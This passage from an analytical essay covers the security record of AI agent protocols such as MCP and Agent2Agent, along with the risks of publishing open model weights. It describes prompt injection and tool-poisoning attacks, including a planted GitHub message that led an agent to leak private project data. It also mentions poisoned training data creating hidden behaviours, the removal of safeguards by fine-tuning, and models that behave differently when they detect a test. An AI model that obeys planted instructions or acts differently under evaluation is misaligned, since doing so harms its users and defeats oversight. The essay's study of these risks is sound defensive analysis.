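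Seller responsibility also does not help people who assemble their own systems from free components. Under the present Act, the makers of the printers and firewalls that stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed would have had to supply a fix during the support period. A company that had downloaded OpenSSL and installed it on its own web server would still have been solely responsible for the flaw.

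## Agent protocols and their security record

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking a series of actions. It might search a database, edit a file or send an email, then use the result to choose its next step. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software has to carry out the actions described in that text.

Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application and an outside service, so ten applications and 100 services would need 1,000 connectors. If everyone builds to one published interface, each application and each service needs only one connector, or 110 in total. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide that interface, and competitors including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it.

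Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits, a fourfold increase during the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of users is much smaller. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that actual use has grown too, with ChatGPT users' agents making 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January.

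### One tool call, step by step

MCP connects a client to a server. The client is part of the AI application, and the server offers tools, which are actions the agent can request. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) uses the example of a travel assistant that plans a trip abroad. A search for flights could go like this:

1. The client asks the travel company's server which tools it offers.
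2. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs, such as two airports and a date.
3. The application gives this list to the model along with the user's request. The model chooses the flight search and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the server a request with the tool's name and inputs. Some applications ask the user for approval first.
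5. The server runs the search and returns the result. The application adds it to the text the model is reading, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

The server can run on the user's computer or a remote machine. In both cases, the model receives the tool descriptions and results as text alongside the user's instructions, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should follow.

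Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and other agents can then send it tasks and track their progress. The travel assistant might hand the hotel booking to a hotel chain's agent without learning which tools or model that agent uses.

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded under the Linux Foundation, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation in 2025, so both protocols now have the same parent organisation. Anyone may propose a change to MCP, but a small group of core maintainers decides whether to accept it, and the lead maintainers can veto that decision.

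### The authentication rules from 2024 to 2026

Authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" in its first version (Model Context Protocol, 2024), though clients and servers could arrange their own. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to MCP's origins as a tool for connecting programs on one computer. The industrial protocol Modbus began in much the same way.

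The second version, released in March 2025, added an authorisation framework (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The framework uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account in another without sharing a password. A login server checks who the person is and issues a token that works as a temporary key. This version also let servers label their tools as read-only or destructive.

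In June 2025 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers separated running tools from handling logins. Parecki (2025), who worked on the change, explained that a dedicated server would now authenticate users and issue tokens. The June changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also requires the client to state which MCP server a token is for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain a token it could use elsewhere.

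The fourth version addressed how a login server identifies an unfamiliar client. Many login servers let unknown clients register themselves automatically. This is convenient for agents but makes it easy to register under a misleading name. The November changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that a client instead publish a description of itself at a web address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) still listed authorisation as a whole as "OPTIONAL".

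Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes in the protocol's fifth version, dated 28 July 2026. When a login server identifies itself in its reply, the client must now check that it is the expected server. This fixes a known vulnerability in OAuth, for which the IETF had published a remedy in 2022. Clients must not reuse one login server's credentials with another, and automatic registration is being phased out. None of the listed changes makes authorisation compulsory.

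The maintainers also set a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it (Delimarsky, 2026, *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*). They can cut this to ninety days if there is no other way to reduce the risk from a flaw that attackers are exploiting or that has a published security advisory. Automatic registration was deprecated in July 2026, so it normally can't be removed from the specification before July 2027.

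The policy applies to individual features and sets no end date for a whole version. Maintainers of the software kits may keep supporting old versions after a feature leaves the specification. At a meeting in March 2026, large companies that use MCP called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

### How far running servers lag

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a scan in late April 2026 that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet. Nearly all of them replied with a protocol version.

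| Version | Main change to authentication | Share of services |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None specified | 8.3% |
| March 2025 | OAuth framework, optional | 89.4% |
| June 2025 | Separate login server, tokens tied to one MCP server | 1.0% |
| November 2025 | New way for clients to identify themselves | 0.7% |
| July 2026 | Stricter checks on login servers | Not yet released |

The remaining services gave no version or a non-standard one. These figures put about 98% of services at least two versions behind, but they may overstate the lag. Censys wrongly described the March 2025 version as the latest, which suggests its scanner may have offered that version. MCP servers were supposed to accept an offered version if they supported it, so many of the 89.4% may also have supported newer versions. The 8.3% is firmer evidence of lag, because a server that supported the March 2025 version would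 normally have accepted it.

Developers also appear to upgrade slowly. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed authentication and authorization in Model Context Protocol* (January 2026) noted that the June 2025 version was more widely implemented than the November version.

Zhou and colleagues measured authentication on 7,973 working remote servers. They found that 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29% required a fixed key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, exposed more than 5,000 customer records, including names, telephone numbers and addresses.

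They then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common problem, automatic registration, affected 96.6% of the servers. The sample probably overstates how common that flaw is, because the researchers chose only servers that offered automatic registration. They also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which were probably better protected than the rest.

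In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) actively tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of the servers tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Some servers without OAuth used a fixed key instead, so the share open to everyone was lower than 91.8%. Servers that require a login are also harder to test from outside, which would bias Padilla's sample towards less protected ones.

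Padilla also found that 41.6% of 464 servers had disappeared three days later, and took this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review. Many of them may have been experiments. Either way, researchers have little time to warn the owner of a server that is online for only a few days, and the owner may put the same flawed code online again at a new address.

### The main kinds of vulnerability

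Some MCP vulnerabilities are ordinary programming mistakes. A server may pass an outsider's input straight to a database or the operating system, which can let the outsider read private records or run commands. Each developer can fix such a mistake without changing the protocol, as OpenSSL did with Heartbleed.

A flaw in shared code or design affects more people at once. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a report by the security company OX Security that a single flaw in how MCP starts local servers put as many as 200,000 servers at risk.

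Other vulnerabilities arise because the model reads everything as text. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides them in a tool's description. In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs showed that a planted message on the code-hosting site GitHub could lead an agent to reveal information from its user's private projects. Stricter authentication would not have helped, because the agent had a valid login and used a legitimate tool. The agent needed only one project but had access to all of them, so narrower permissions would have helped.

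The NSA warned that a server the user has approved can often gain new abilities or access to more data without further approval. Microsoft had the same problem with CrowdStrike's kernel driver, whose behavior could change after Microsoft had approved it.

### One place to log and block

A common protocol lets a company send its agents' calls through a gateway, a program between the agents and the servers. The gateway can record each call, check it against the company's rules and refuse it if it breaks them. If the company used 1,000 private connectors instead, it would have to add these functions to each one or work out what each connector's messages meant.

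The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol makes gateways simpler. Remote requests must now give the method and the tool's name in a header, the labelled part at the front of a web message, so a gateway can authorise calls from the header alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub no longer inspects the body of every request, because the headers contain what it needs for logging and for spotting leaked passwords and keys. The specification also includes an error for headers that do not match the body, since a request could otherwise name a harmless tool in its header and call a dangerous one.

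Servers can also pause a call and ask the user to confirm it more easily than before. Supabase, a database company, plans to do this before an agent runs a query that would delete data.

The July version dropped sessions, which linked a client's calls. A gateway now has to check every call separately, and Kale argues that much of the security work has moved from the protocol to the developers of each client and server. If a server needs to remember something between calls, it can give the agent a short text called a handle to send back later. Anyone who obtains the handle may be able to use it unless the server also checks who is sending it.

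The maintainers also deprecated MCP's own logging feature and recommended OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The July version specifies how requests should carry OpenTelemetry's tracking identifiers, so investigators can still link a series of calls if developers include those identifiers. The NSA complained in May that many implementations kept minimal logs or none. It recommended logging every call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, if possible, a hash of the result.

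A gateway can monitor only the calls that pass through it. Servers on the user's own computer may exchange messages with the agent without using the company's network, and an agent that can run commands does not need MCP. Zhou and colleagues note that Anthropic's own recent guidance points developers towards command-line tools for some local work.

### Knowing which agent acted

A log is much more useful if each agent keeps the same identity across services. An investigator could then follow one agent through several companies' records, and a service could block that agent without blocking its owner. MCP does not yet provide such an identity. Its clients are supposed to state a name and version with each request, but these are only labels the developer chooses. A token may show whose account the agent is using, but two agents working for the same person can look identical.

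In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to AI agents. It asked for comments on questions such as how to link an agent to the person who authorised it. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) proposed principles for the systems that would manage these identities. The article is the second in a NIST series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation. Developers are free to ignore it, and email had a similar gap between publishing a check and getting people to use it.

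### What the record leaves out

The sample tool call in the maintainers' announcement of the July version contains the tool's name ("search"), the input ("otters"), and the client's name and version. It does not contain the user's instruction, the other text the model had read or the model's reasons for searching. A similar record of the attack on GitHub users would have shown an authorised agent using permitted tools. An investigator would have needed the text the agent had read to find out that a planted message had caused the calls.

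The application that runs the agent usually has that text, and may also have the model's written reasoning, though this reasoning may leave out what influenced the model's choice. The application's maker decides how long to keep these records and who may see them, and the text may include the user's private messages. MCP gives outsiders a standard view of an agent's actions, much as the OBD-II port gives mechanics a standard view of a car's faults, but the maker controls any record of the reasons for those actions.

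Some of the information a gateway receives also comes unverified from the server. Servers label their own tools as read-only or destructive, so a dishonest server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The gateway records the call and the reply, but someone has to check the files to know what happened to them. Still, a gateway's log is better evidence than one the agent writes, because the agent cannot alter the gateway's log if the company has set it up properly.

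The Agent2Agent protocol makes the reasons for an action harder to trace. If a travel assistant delegates a booking to a hotel chain's agent, the assistant's owner can log the task and the outcome, but the hotel chain holds the record of everything in between. The contract between the owner and the hotel chain would have to say who must produce that record after a failure.

### Whether openness or haste explains the record

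Supporters of open protocols say they prevent lock-in. A company that has built an MCP server can offer it to users of both ChatGPT and Claude, and a customer can change AI provider without replacing every connector. In the announcement of the July version, Tina Schuchman of Microsoft said that "open protocols create bigger ecosystems than any one company can build alone". Microsoft sells products that use MCP, but Anthropic's main competitors have adopted the protocol, which is good evidence for her point.

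Openness has also quickly brought the protocol a lot of outside review. Zhou and colleagues, Padilla and Censys could find and examine servers whose owners they had never met, because every server answers the same opening message. Zhou and colleagues obtained nine public vulnerability identifiers. Of Padilla's 68 findings, 19 are now public and the rest are under embargo while the owners work on them. Each of these studies would have been far harder with private connectors.

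The NSA writes that MCP's adoption "has outpaced the development of its security model". It compares MCP with early web protocols, whose loose specifications gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocols safely. For example, MCP's specification leaves audit logs largely to developers and does not require tokens to expire. Developers who want to connect a database quickly have little reason to add protections that nobody demands.

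Both claims can be true, since the first is mostly about inspection and the second is about what developers built. They conflict over what would have happened without MCP. Padilla notes that researchers had documented prompt injection in AI agents before MCP existed, and private connectors would have had the same weakness. Their owners could also have forgotten to require a login, and outsiders would have been less likely to notice. But MCP made it easy to connect an agent to a company's email or customer records, so more people did it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Some of the resulting harm therefore came from the protocol's wide adoption, just as some harm came from the growth of the internet under TCP/IP.

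### Comparison with email and TLS

MCP's maintainers added authentication much sooner than email's did. Email got its first optional check on senders 24 years after the 1982 standard, while MCP got an optional framework in under five months. MCP's designers could use OAuth, which was already widespread, and they risked breaking few existing servers.

However, optional protection has had similar results in both cases. Email authentication spread much faster once governments and large mailbox providers set deadlines. The makers of the main AI applications could likewise set a date after which they refuse to connect to servers that use old versions of MCP. That would not protect a server that has no login, because an attacker can connect to it directly. Hosting companies are better placed to protect those servers. Padilla points out that popular hosting services give each new server a public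 address without requiring a login. They could require a login by default and let the owner of a harmless service, such as weather forecasts, turn it off.

The comparison with TLS is less favourable. Researchers could examine drafts of TLS 1.3 for over four years before its release. MCP has had five versions in less than 21 months, and researchers have mostly studied servers already in use, which is closer to how the IETF handled earlier versions of TLS. The maintainers now plan to release two versions a year on a fixed timetable (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*), which gives reviewers a clearer idea of when to examine a draft.

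More time would help mainly with the login rules, which researchers can model and prove secure much as they did for TLS. Prompt injection is harder because nobody has precisely defined when a model is following its user and when it is following text it has read, so there is no comparable property to prove.

MCP could still retire old designs faster than TLS did. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999 and did not formally deprecate it until 2021. MCP's maintainers can remove a feature after a year, before too many systems depend on it. But they cannot make server owners upgrade, and the main software kits still let older clients and servers connect, so most owners did not need to change anything in July.

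## What carries over to open model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and let customers use the models only through company servers. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model or train it further for other purposes. Supporters of publication often cite the history of software, where they believe openness made systems safer. But weights are neither an interface nor source code, so the lessons of that history may not all apply.

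### The argument from software history

More than 1,800 people have signed Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper on Microsoft's monopoly. The signatories accepted that malicious people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison", though they disagreed about how developers should release models. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, later urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models.

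The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, makes the comparison more bluntly in *Mozilla Foundation on Trustworthy AI*, which holds that open source "proved to be the best way to make software itself secure". The evidence on software does not support so strong a claim. Schryen found no statistically significant difference in severity between the flaws of open and closed packages, and Ransbotham found that attackers exploited known flaws in open software sooner than those in closed software.

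Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, compared AI with Unix in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Large companies had each developed a closed version of Unix before open-source Linux became the standard, and he expected AI to develop similarly. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly.

Two other 2024 papers drew more cautious lessons. Officials at CISA saw value in open models but distinguished harm that a user intends from harm caused by an unintended flaw in the model. On Lawfare, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma preferred the term "open-access AI" because models such as Meta's Llama had licence restrictions that open-source software does not.

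In 2026 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that a market stays open when customers can easily swap one component for another, so protocols such as MCP matter more than whether a laboratory publishes its weights. He recalled that the Apache web server beat Netscape's and Microsoft's because outsiders could extend it without asking permission. This is a good argument about competition, but it is less relevant to safety, because a customer's freedom to change models does not stop somebody else from misusing one.

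### The case for evidence before release

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They thought developers could often achieve the aims of openness in other ways, such as by giving selected researchers access.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argued in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer should open a model only if it can show credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks, with several tiers of access for models that fall short. They acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. They also pointed out that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

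Requiring developers to show that a model is harmless before they release its weights reverses the Carterfone decision, which made the telephone companies show that a device was harmful. The difference is reasonable because the FCC could revoke its approval of a telephone, while nobody can recall published weights. But it is impossible to prove that a model is harmless in every respect. The FCC's Part 68 rules avoided this problem for telephones by requiring makers to meet published limits, but nobody has yet agreed on such limits for open models.

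Developers have continued to publish weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) describes powerful open models as a standard part of the market and notes that Google and OpenAI have released some alongside their closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on how developers should manage the risks of open models. The dispute is now mostly about which models developers should hold back and what tests should come before release.

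### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that people judge an open model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. A model that gives instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds little, however alarming the instructions look. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the harm, and who would cause it.
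2. Estimate how much of this harm would occur without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They concluded that the research available in 2024 was too thin to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the alternatives.

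In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart at NIST compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with other models. They used 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code to measure how far each model got towards a working attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

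According to NIST, the testers turned off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, so the result shows what each model can do. A criminal using a closed model would normally face those safeguards and could lose the account. K3 could therefore add to the danger even though it was less capable, because the stronger models were harder to use for crime.

### What outsiders can learn from weights

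Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, reviewed the research on whether the security benefits of open-source software extend to language models. They considered even the most open kind, whose developer publishes the weights, the training data and the pipeline (the code and settings used in training). For each of these parts, they examined whether publication would help or hinder four possible adversaries:

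- a user who wants harmful answers, or who plants instructions for the model to read
- an outsider who plants harmful training data or distributes altered copies
- a dishonest employee of the developer
- a dishonest developer

If the maker of an open-source program has arranged for reproducible builds, anyone can rebuild the program from its source code and check that the result matches the maker's version bit for bit. No practical equivalent exists for a large model, because training it again would be extremely expensive and would produce different weights even with the same data and code. An outsider therefore cannot confirm that the published data and pipeline produced the published weights.

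The weights are also much harder to understand than source code. A programmer can usually follow what a section of code does, but particular weights have no clear link to particular behaviour. The training data is readable, but there is too much of it to examine closely, and a few planted documents can be enough to create a hidden behaviour. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of even a fully transparent model still have to trust its developer. Their review covers the most that users could check with current tools, and does not estimate how often developers are dishonest.

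One possible remedy resembles Certificate Transparency. In attested training, a protected area of a chip runs the training code and signs a record containing hashes of the data and the finished weights. Anyone can then check that the published files match the record. The user has to trust the chip's maker instead of the model's developer. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only for small models and for limited further training.

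Most open models come with much less information. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that weights alone don't show how a model was made. Without the training data and methods, outside researchers can observe what a model does but cannot fully explain why, or verify its developer's safety claims.

Researchers who have a model's weights can still test exactly the file that other people are running. Tan and colleagues note that people who test a closed model through its maker's servers often cannot tell which version they are testing, or whether it matches the one customers use. The company may also watch their work and withdraw access. Testing the weights directly would rule out one form of Volkswagen's deception, in which the maker changes the product's behaviour during a test, but a model may still behave differently if it detects the test. Tse and colleagues warn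 that the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Tse and colleagues note that some research into why models behave as they do needs direct access to the weights. Its findings can also help users of closed models. Zingg and colleagues observe that researchers learned much of what they know about weaknesses in language models from open ones and later applied it to closed ones. But attackers can benefit too, because some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones.

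### Why a released model is hard to correct

A company that hosts its model can change it for every customer at once, filter its answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A developer that has published weights can release a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

Server owners had good reason to install the Heartbleed fix because they were at risk themselves. Zingg and colleagues point out that this incentive disappears when the flaw is that a model will help its user harm other people. A user who wants that help will keep the old version. Updates by honest users do not make anyone safer, because the attacker does not use their copies.

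Anderson's equivalence argument assumes that each repair removes a flaw from the system attackers face. That assumption fails for downloaded weights, because attackers choose which version to use. Defenders can still benefit from open models, mostly by using them to find and fix flaws in other software. That benefit depends on people installing the fixes quickly, which the backlog of AI-found flaws has made harder.

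Some problems resemble ordinary vulnerabilities. If planted instructions can make a company's customer-service agent reveal private records, the company will want a better model. But it may have trained its copy further, and an update to the original could undo that training or be incompatible with it. Reliable repairs are also scarce. Zingg and colleagues report that quick methods of removing a dangerous behaviour sometimes only hide it, and that only retraining the model from scratch is sure to work.

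Developers therefore have to put most of their effort into precautions before release. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the earliest training data one of the most durable precautions. In recent studies, models that never learned the material resisted later attempts to teach it to them far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training. The filtered models did as well on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete because a user can still give the model dangerous information and ask for help with it.

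### Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company noticed this extra training made the model steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

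Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which asked models to turn recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
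| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Since Moonshot started from K3, the removal could not affect anything that K3 had already learned. It also came later in training than the filtering that Tse and colleagues recommend. Maier mentions no test of how much of the lost skill someone could restore with further training, which would best show whether the precaution lasts.

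Moonshot said it did not want open models to push AI's hacking abilities beyond the current limit, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier took this argument seriously but noted that outsiders could not check the comparison with closed models because it was based on Moonshot's internal test.

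An outside test has since supported the claim about relative position. After the weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a closed model, in June 2026, so the open model was about five months behind, within the four to seven months AISI had estimated in July. Neither model completed the hardest network.

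AISI regards this gap as advance notice of when a capability will become available without the protections closed developers can apply. Five months is enough for the operators of a well-run website to prepare, but it is little time for phones that receive kernel fixes only after months or for industrial controllers that stay in service for decades.

The scores also show a weakness in judging each release by its marginal risk. DeepSeek's open model had already outscored K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so on that measure releasing K3.1 Pro added nothing to what attackers could download. But if ten models in a row each beat the best existing open model by three points, each addition would look small, and together they would add 30 points. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

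### Who answers for a modified copy

One company may train an open model, another adapt it, a website distribute the adapted copy, a hosting company run it and a fifth business build it into a product. If the product causes harm, any of the five could have caused it. Tse and colleagues write that it remains unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes after release.

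Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The original developer of an open model with systemic risk must still evaluate it, test it against attacks and report serious incidents. But Zingg and colleagues note that the Act relaxes some duties for models released under open-source licences, which could reduce scrutiny of those models.

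Rules for people who modify models work only if someone can identify those people. Jia Tan, who inserted the backdoor in xz, has never been held accountable, and a person who uploads an altered model can be just as anonymous. Developers are working on ways to mark weights so that investigators can trace a copy to its source. Tse and colleagues report that a determined person can defeat these marks, though the marks make anonymous misuse harder.

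Licences offer little help with safety oversight. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3's licence allows people to use, change and redistribute the model. It requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and some large products to display Moonshot's branding. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue and reputation rather than the public. Stricter terms may not be enforceable. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite a clear prohibition.

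Responsibility is clearer when a company sells a product that contains an open model. Lawmakers can treat the model as the Cyber Resilience Act treats free software components, and hold the seller responsible for the whole product. Organisations that use AI agents internally can also assign responsibility in advance. Before they connect an agent to real data, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises them to establish who owns it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, TechInformed reports.

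Neither approach reaches a criminal who runs a model on a private machine. A company that hosts a model has account records and may notice a pattern of abuse. The developer of an open model cannot see how people use it after they download it, so the police have to find the criminal without the developer's help.

Deciding what the original developer should owe is harder. Anderson and Moore's principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk supports holding the developer liable, because nobody else can act before release. But EU law exempts people who write free code without pay, and a university that publishes a small model is more like them than like Moonshot. Basing duties on what a model can do could reconcile the two, with the strictest duties for the few developers whose models are nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

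### Between closed and fully open

Developers have tried several intermediate forms of access, which keep different parts of what openness offers.

Some developers release their models in stages. OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2 before the full one, citing fears of misuse. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, first let selected security partners test that model, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare and gives the developer a last chance to withhold the weights, but it offers no protection once they are published.

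In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. Someone leaked them to the public on 3 March, a week after the announcement, as Björkegren recounts. Meta initially tried to take down the copies, and that July it published the next version openly. The GSM ciphers stayed secret for years partly because only companies under contract had them, and a file that many researchers can copy is much harder to protect.

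**Access for auditors.** A developer can let outside examiners work with the weights on its own premises or under a confidentiality agreement. The developer can still correct the model, but few people get to examine it, and the developer might choose them and decide what they can publish. The public likewise learned little from the committee that monitored Microsoft, because the committee could not publish its findings.

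**Published training data.** A few developers, including the American institute Ai2 and the Swiss makers of Apertus, publish most or all of their training data along with the weights. Outsiders can then check whether a model that did well on a test was trained on its questions. But publishing the data makes it easier for copyright holders to sue, and Zingg and colleagues report that fewer developers now do it. Zingg and colleagues also found no notable model whose developer had published the data but withheld the weights, although this would allow some inspection without irreversibly releasing the weights.

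With hosted access, outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer keeps all its means of correcting the model, but researchers cannot look inside it or be sure that it will stay the same. Paid access with better guarantees, such as a fixed version and a promise not to cut off critics, would solve some of these problems without releasing the weights.

### A method for deciding on release

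In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI published a framework to try to turn these considerations into a procedure. They started with an earlier framework for AI models in general and replaced each step that relied on the developer's control over a model in use with one that would still work after the developer had published the weights.

The method has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and deciding who governs the process. To set a threshold, the developer considers together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because the developer cannot filter requests or close accounts once the weights are released.

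Developers should also test the model that an attacker could make from the weights, as well as the one they plan to release. They do this by attempting the modifications themselves before publication. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified copies, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release or access for approved users.
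- **Red:** the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends the release.

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it. Distribution sites can remove their copies and defenders can prepare, but private copies will remain.

The framework is more useful than a general call for caution because it specifies which tests a developer should run and what to do with the results. But it leaves the threshold to overall judgement, so two developers could reach different conclusions about similar models. It is also voluntary, and one of its two sponsors sells models it would cover. An admission test like Part 68 would need published limits and an examiner the developer could not dismiss.

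The table applies the historical mechanisms to open weights, taking publication of the weights alone as the usual case.

| Historical mechanism | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders run the same test on every product, as with ZMap | Applies to published models | Anyone can test the exact file that others use, but not copies that people modify in private |
| Reviewers read a design and prove it secure, as with TLS 1.3 | Fails | Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights |
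| Many people look for flaws, as with Linux | In part | Outsiders find flaws, but their findings seldom lead to a reliable repair |
| A public log exposes false copies, as with Certificate Transparency | In part | A hash identifies an altered file, but no log covers every copy |
| One fix serves every product, as with OpenSSL | Fails for misuse, in part for other flaws | Attackers keep the old version, and modified copies may not accept the new one |
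| Dominant companies refuse an old version, as with SSL 3.0 | In part | Hosting companies can refuse a model, but private machines can still run it |
| Several makers limit shared failures, as with web servers | In part | Many products may derive from the same few models |
| A product passes a test before connecting, as under Part 68 | In part | Developers can test before release, but nobody can disconnect the model later |
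| The seller answers for its components, as under the Cyber Resilience Act | In part | The rule reaches companies that sell products, but not anonymous modifiers or private users |
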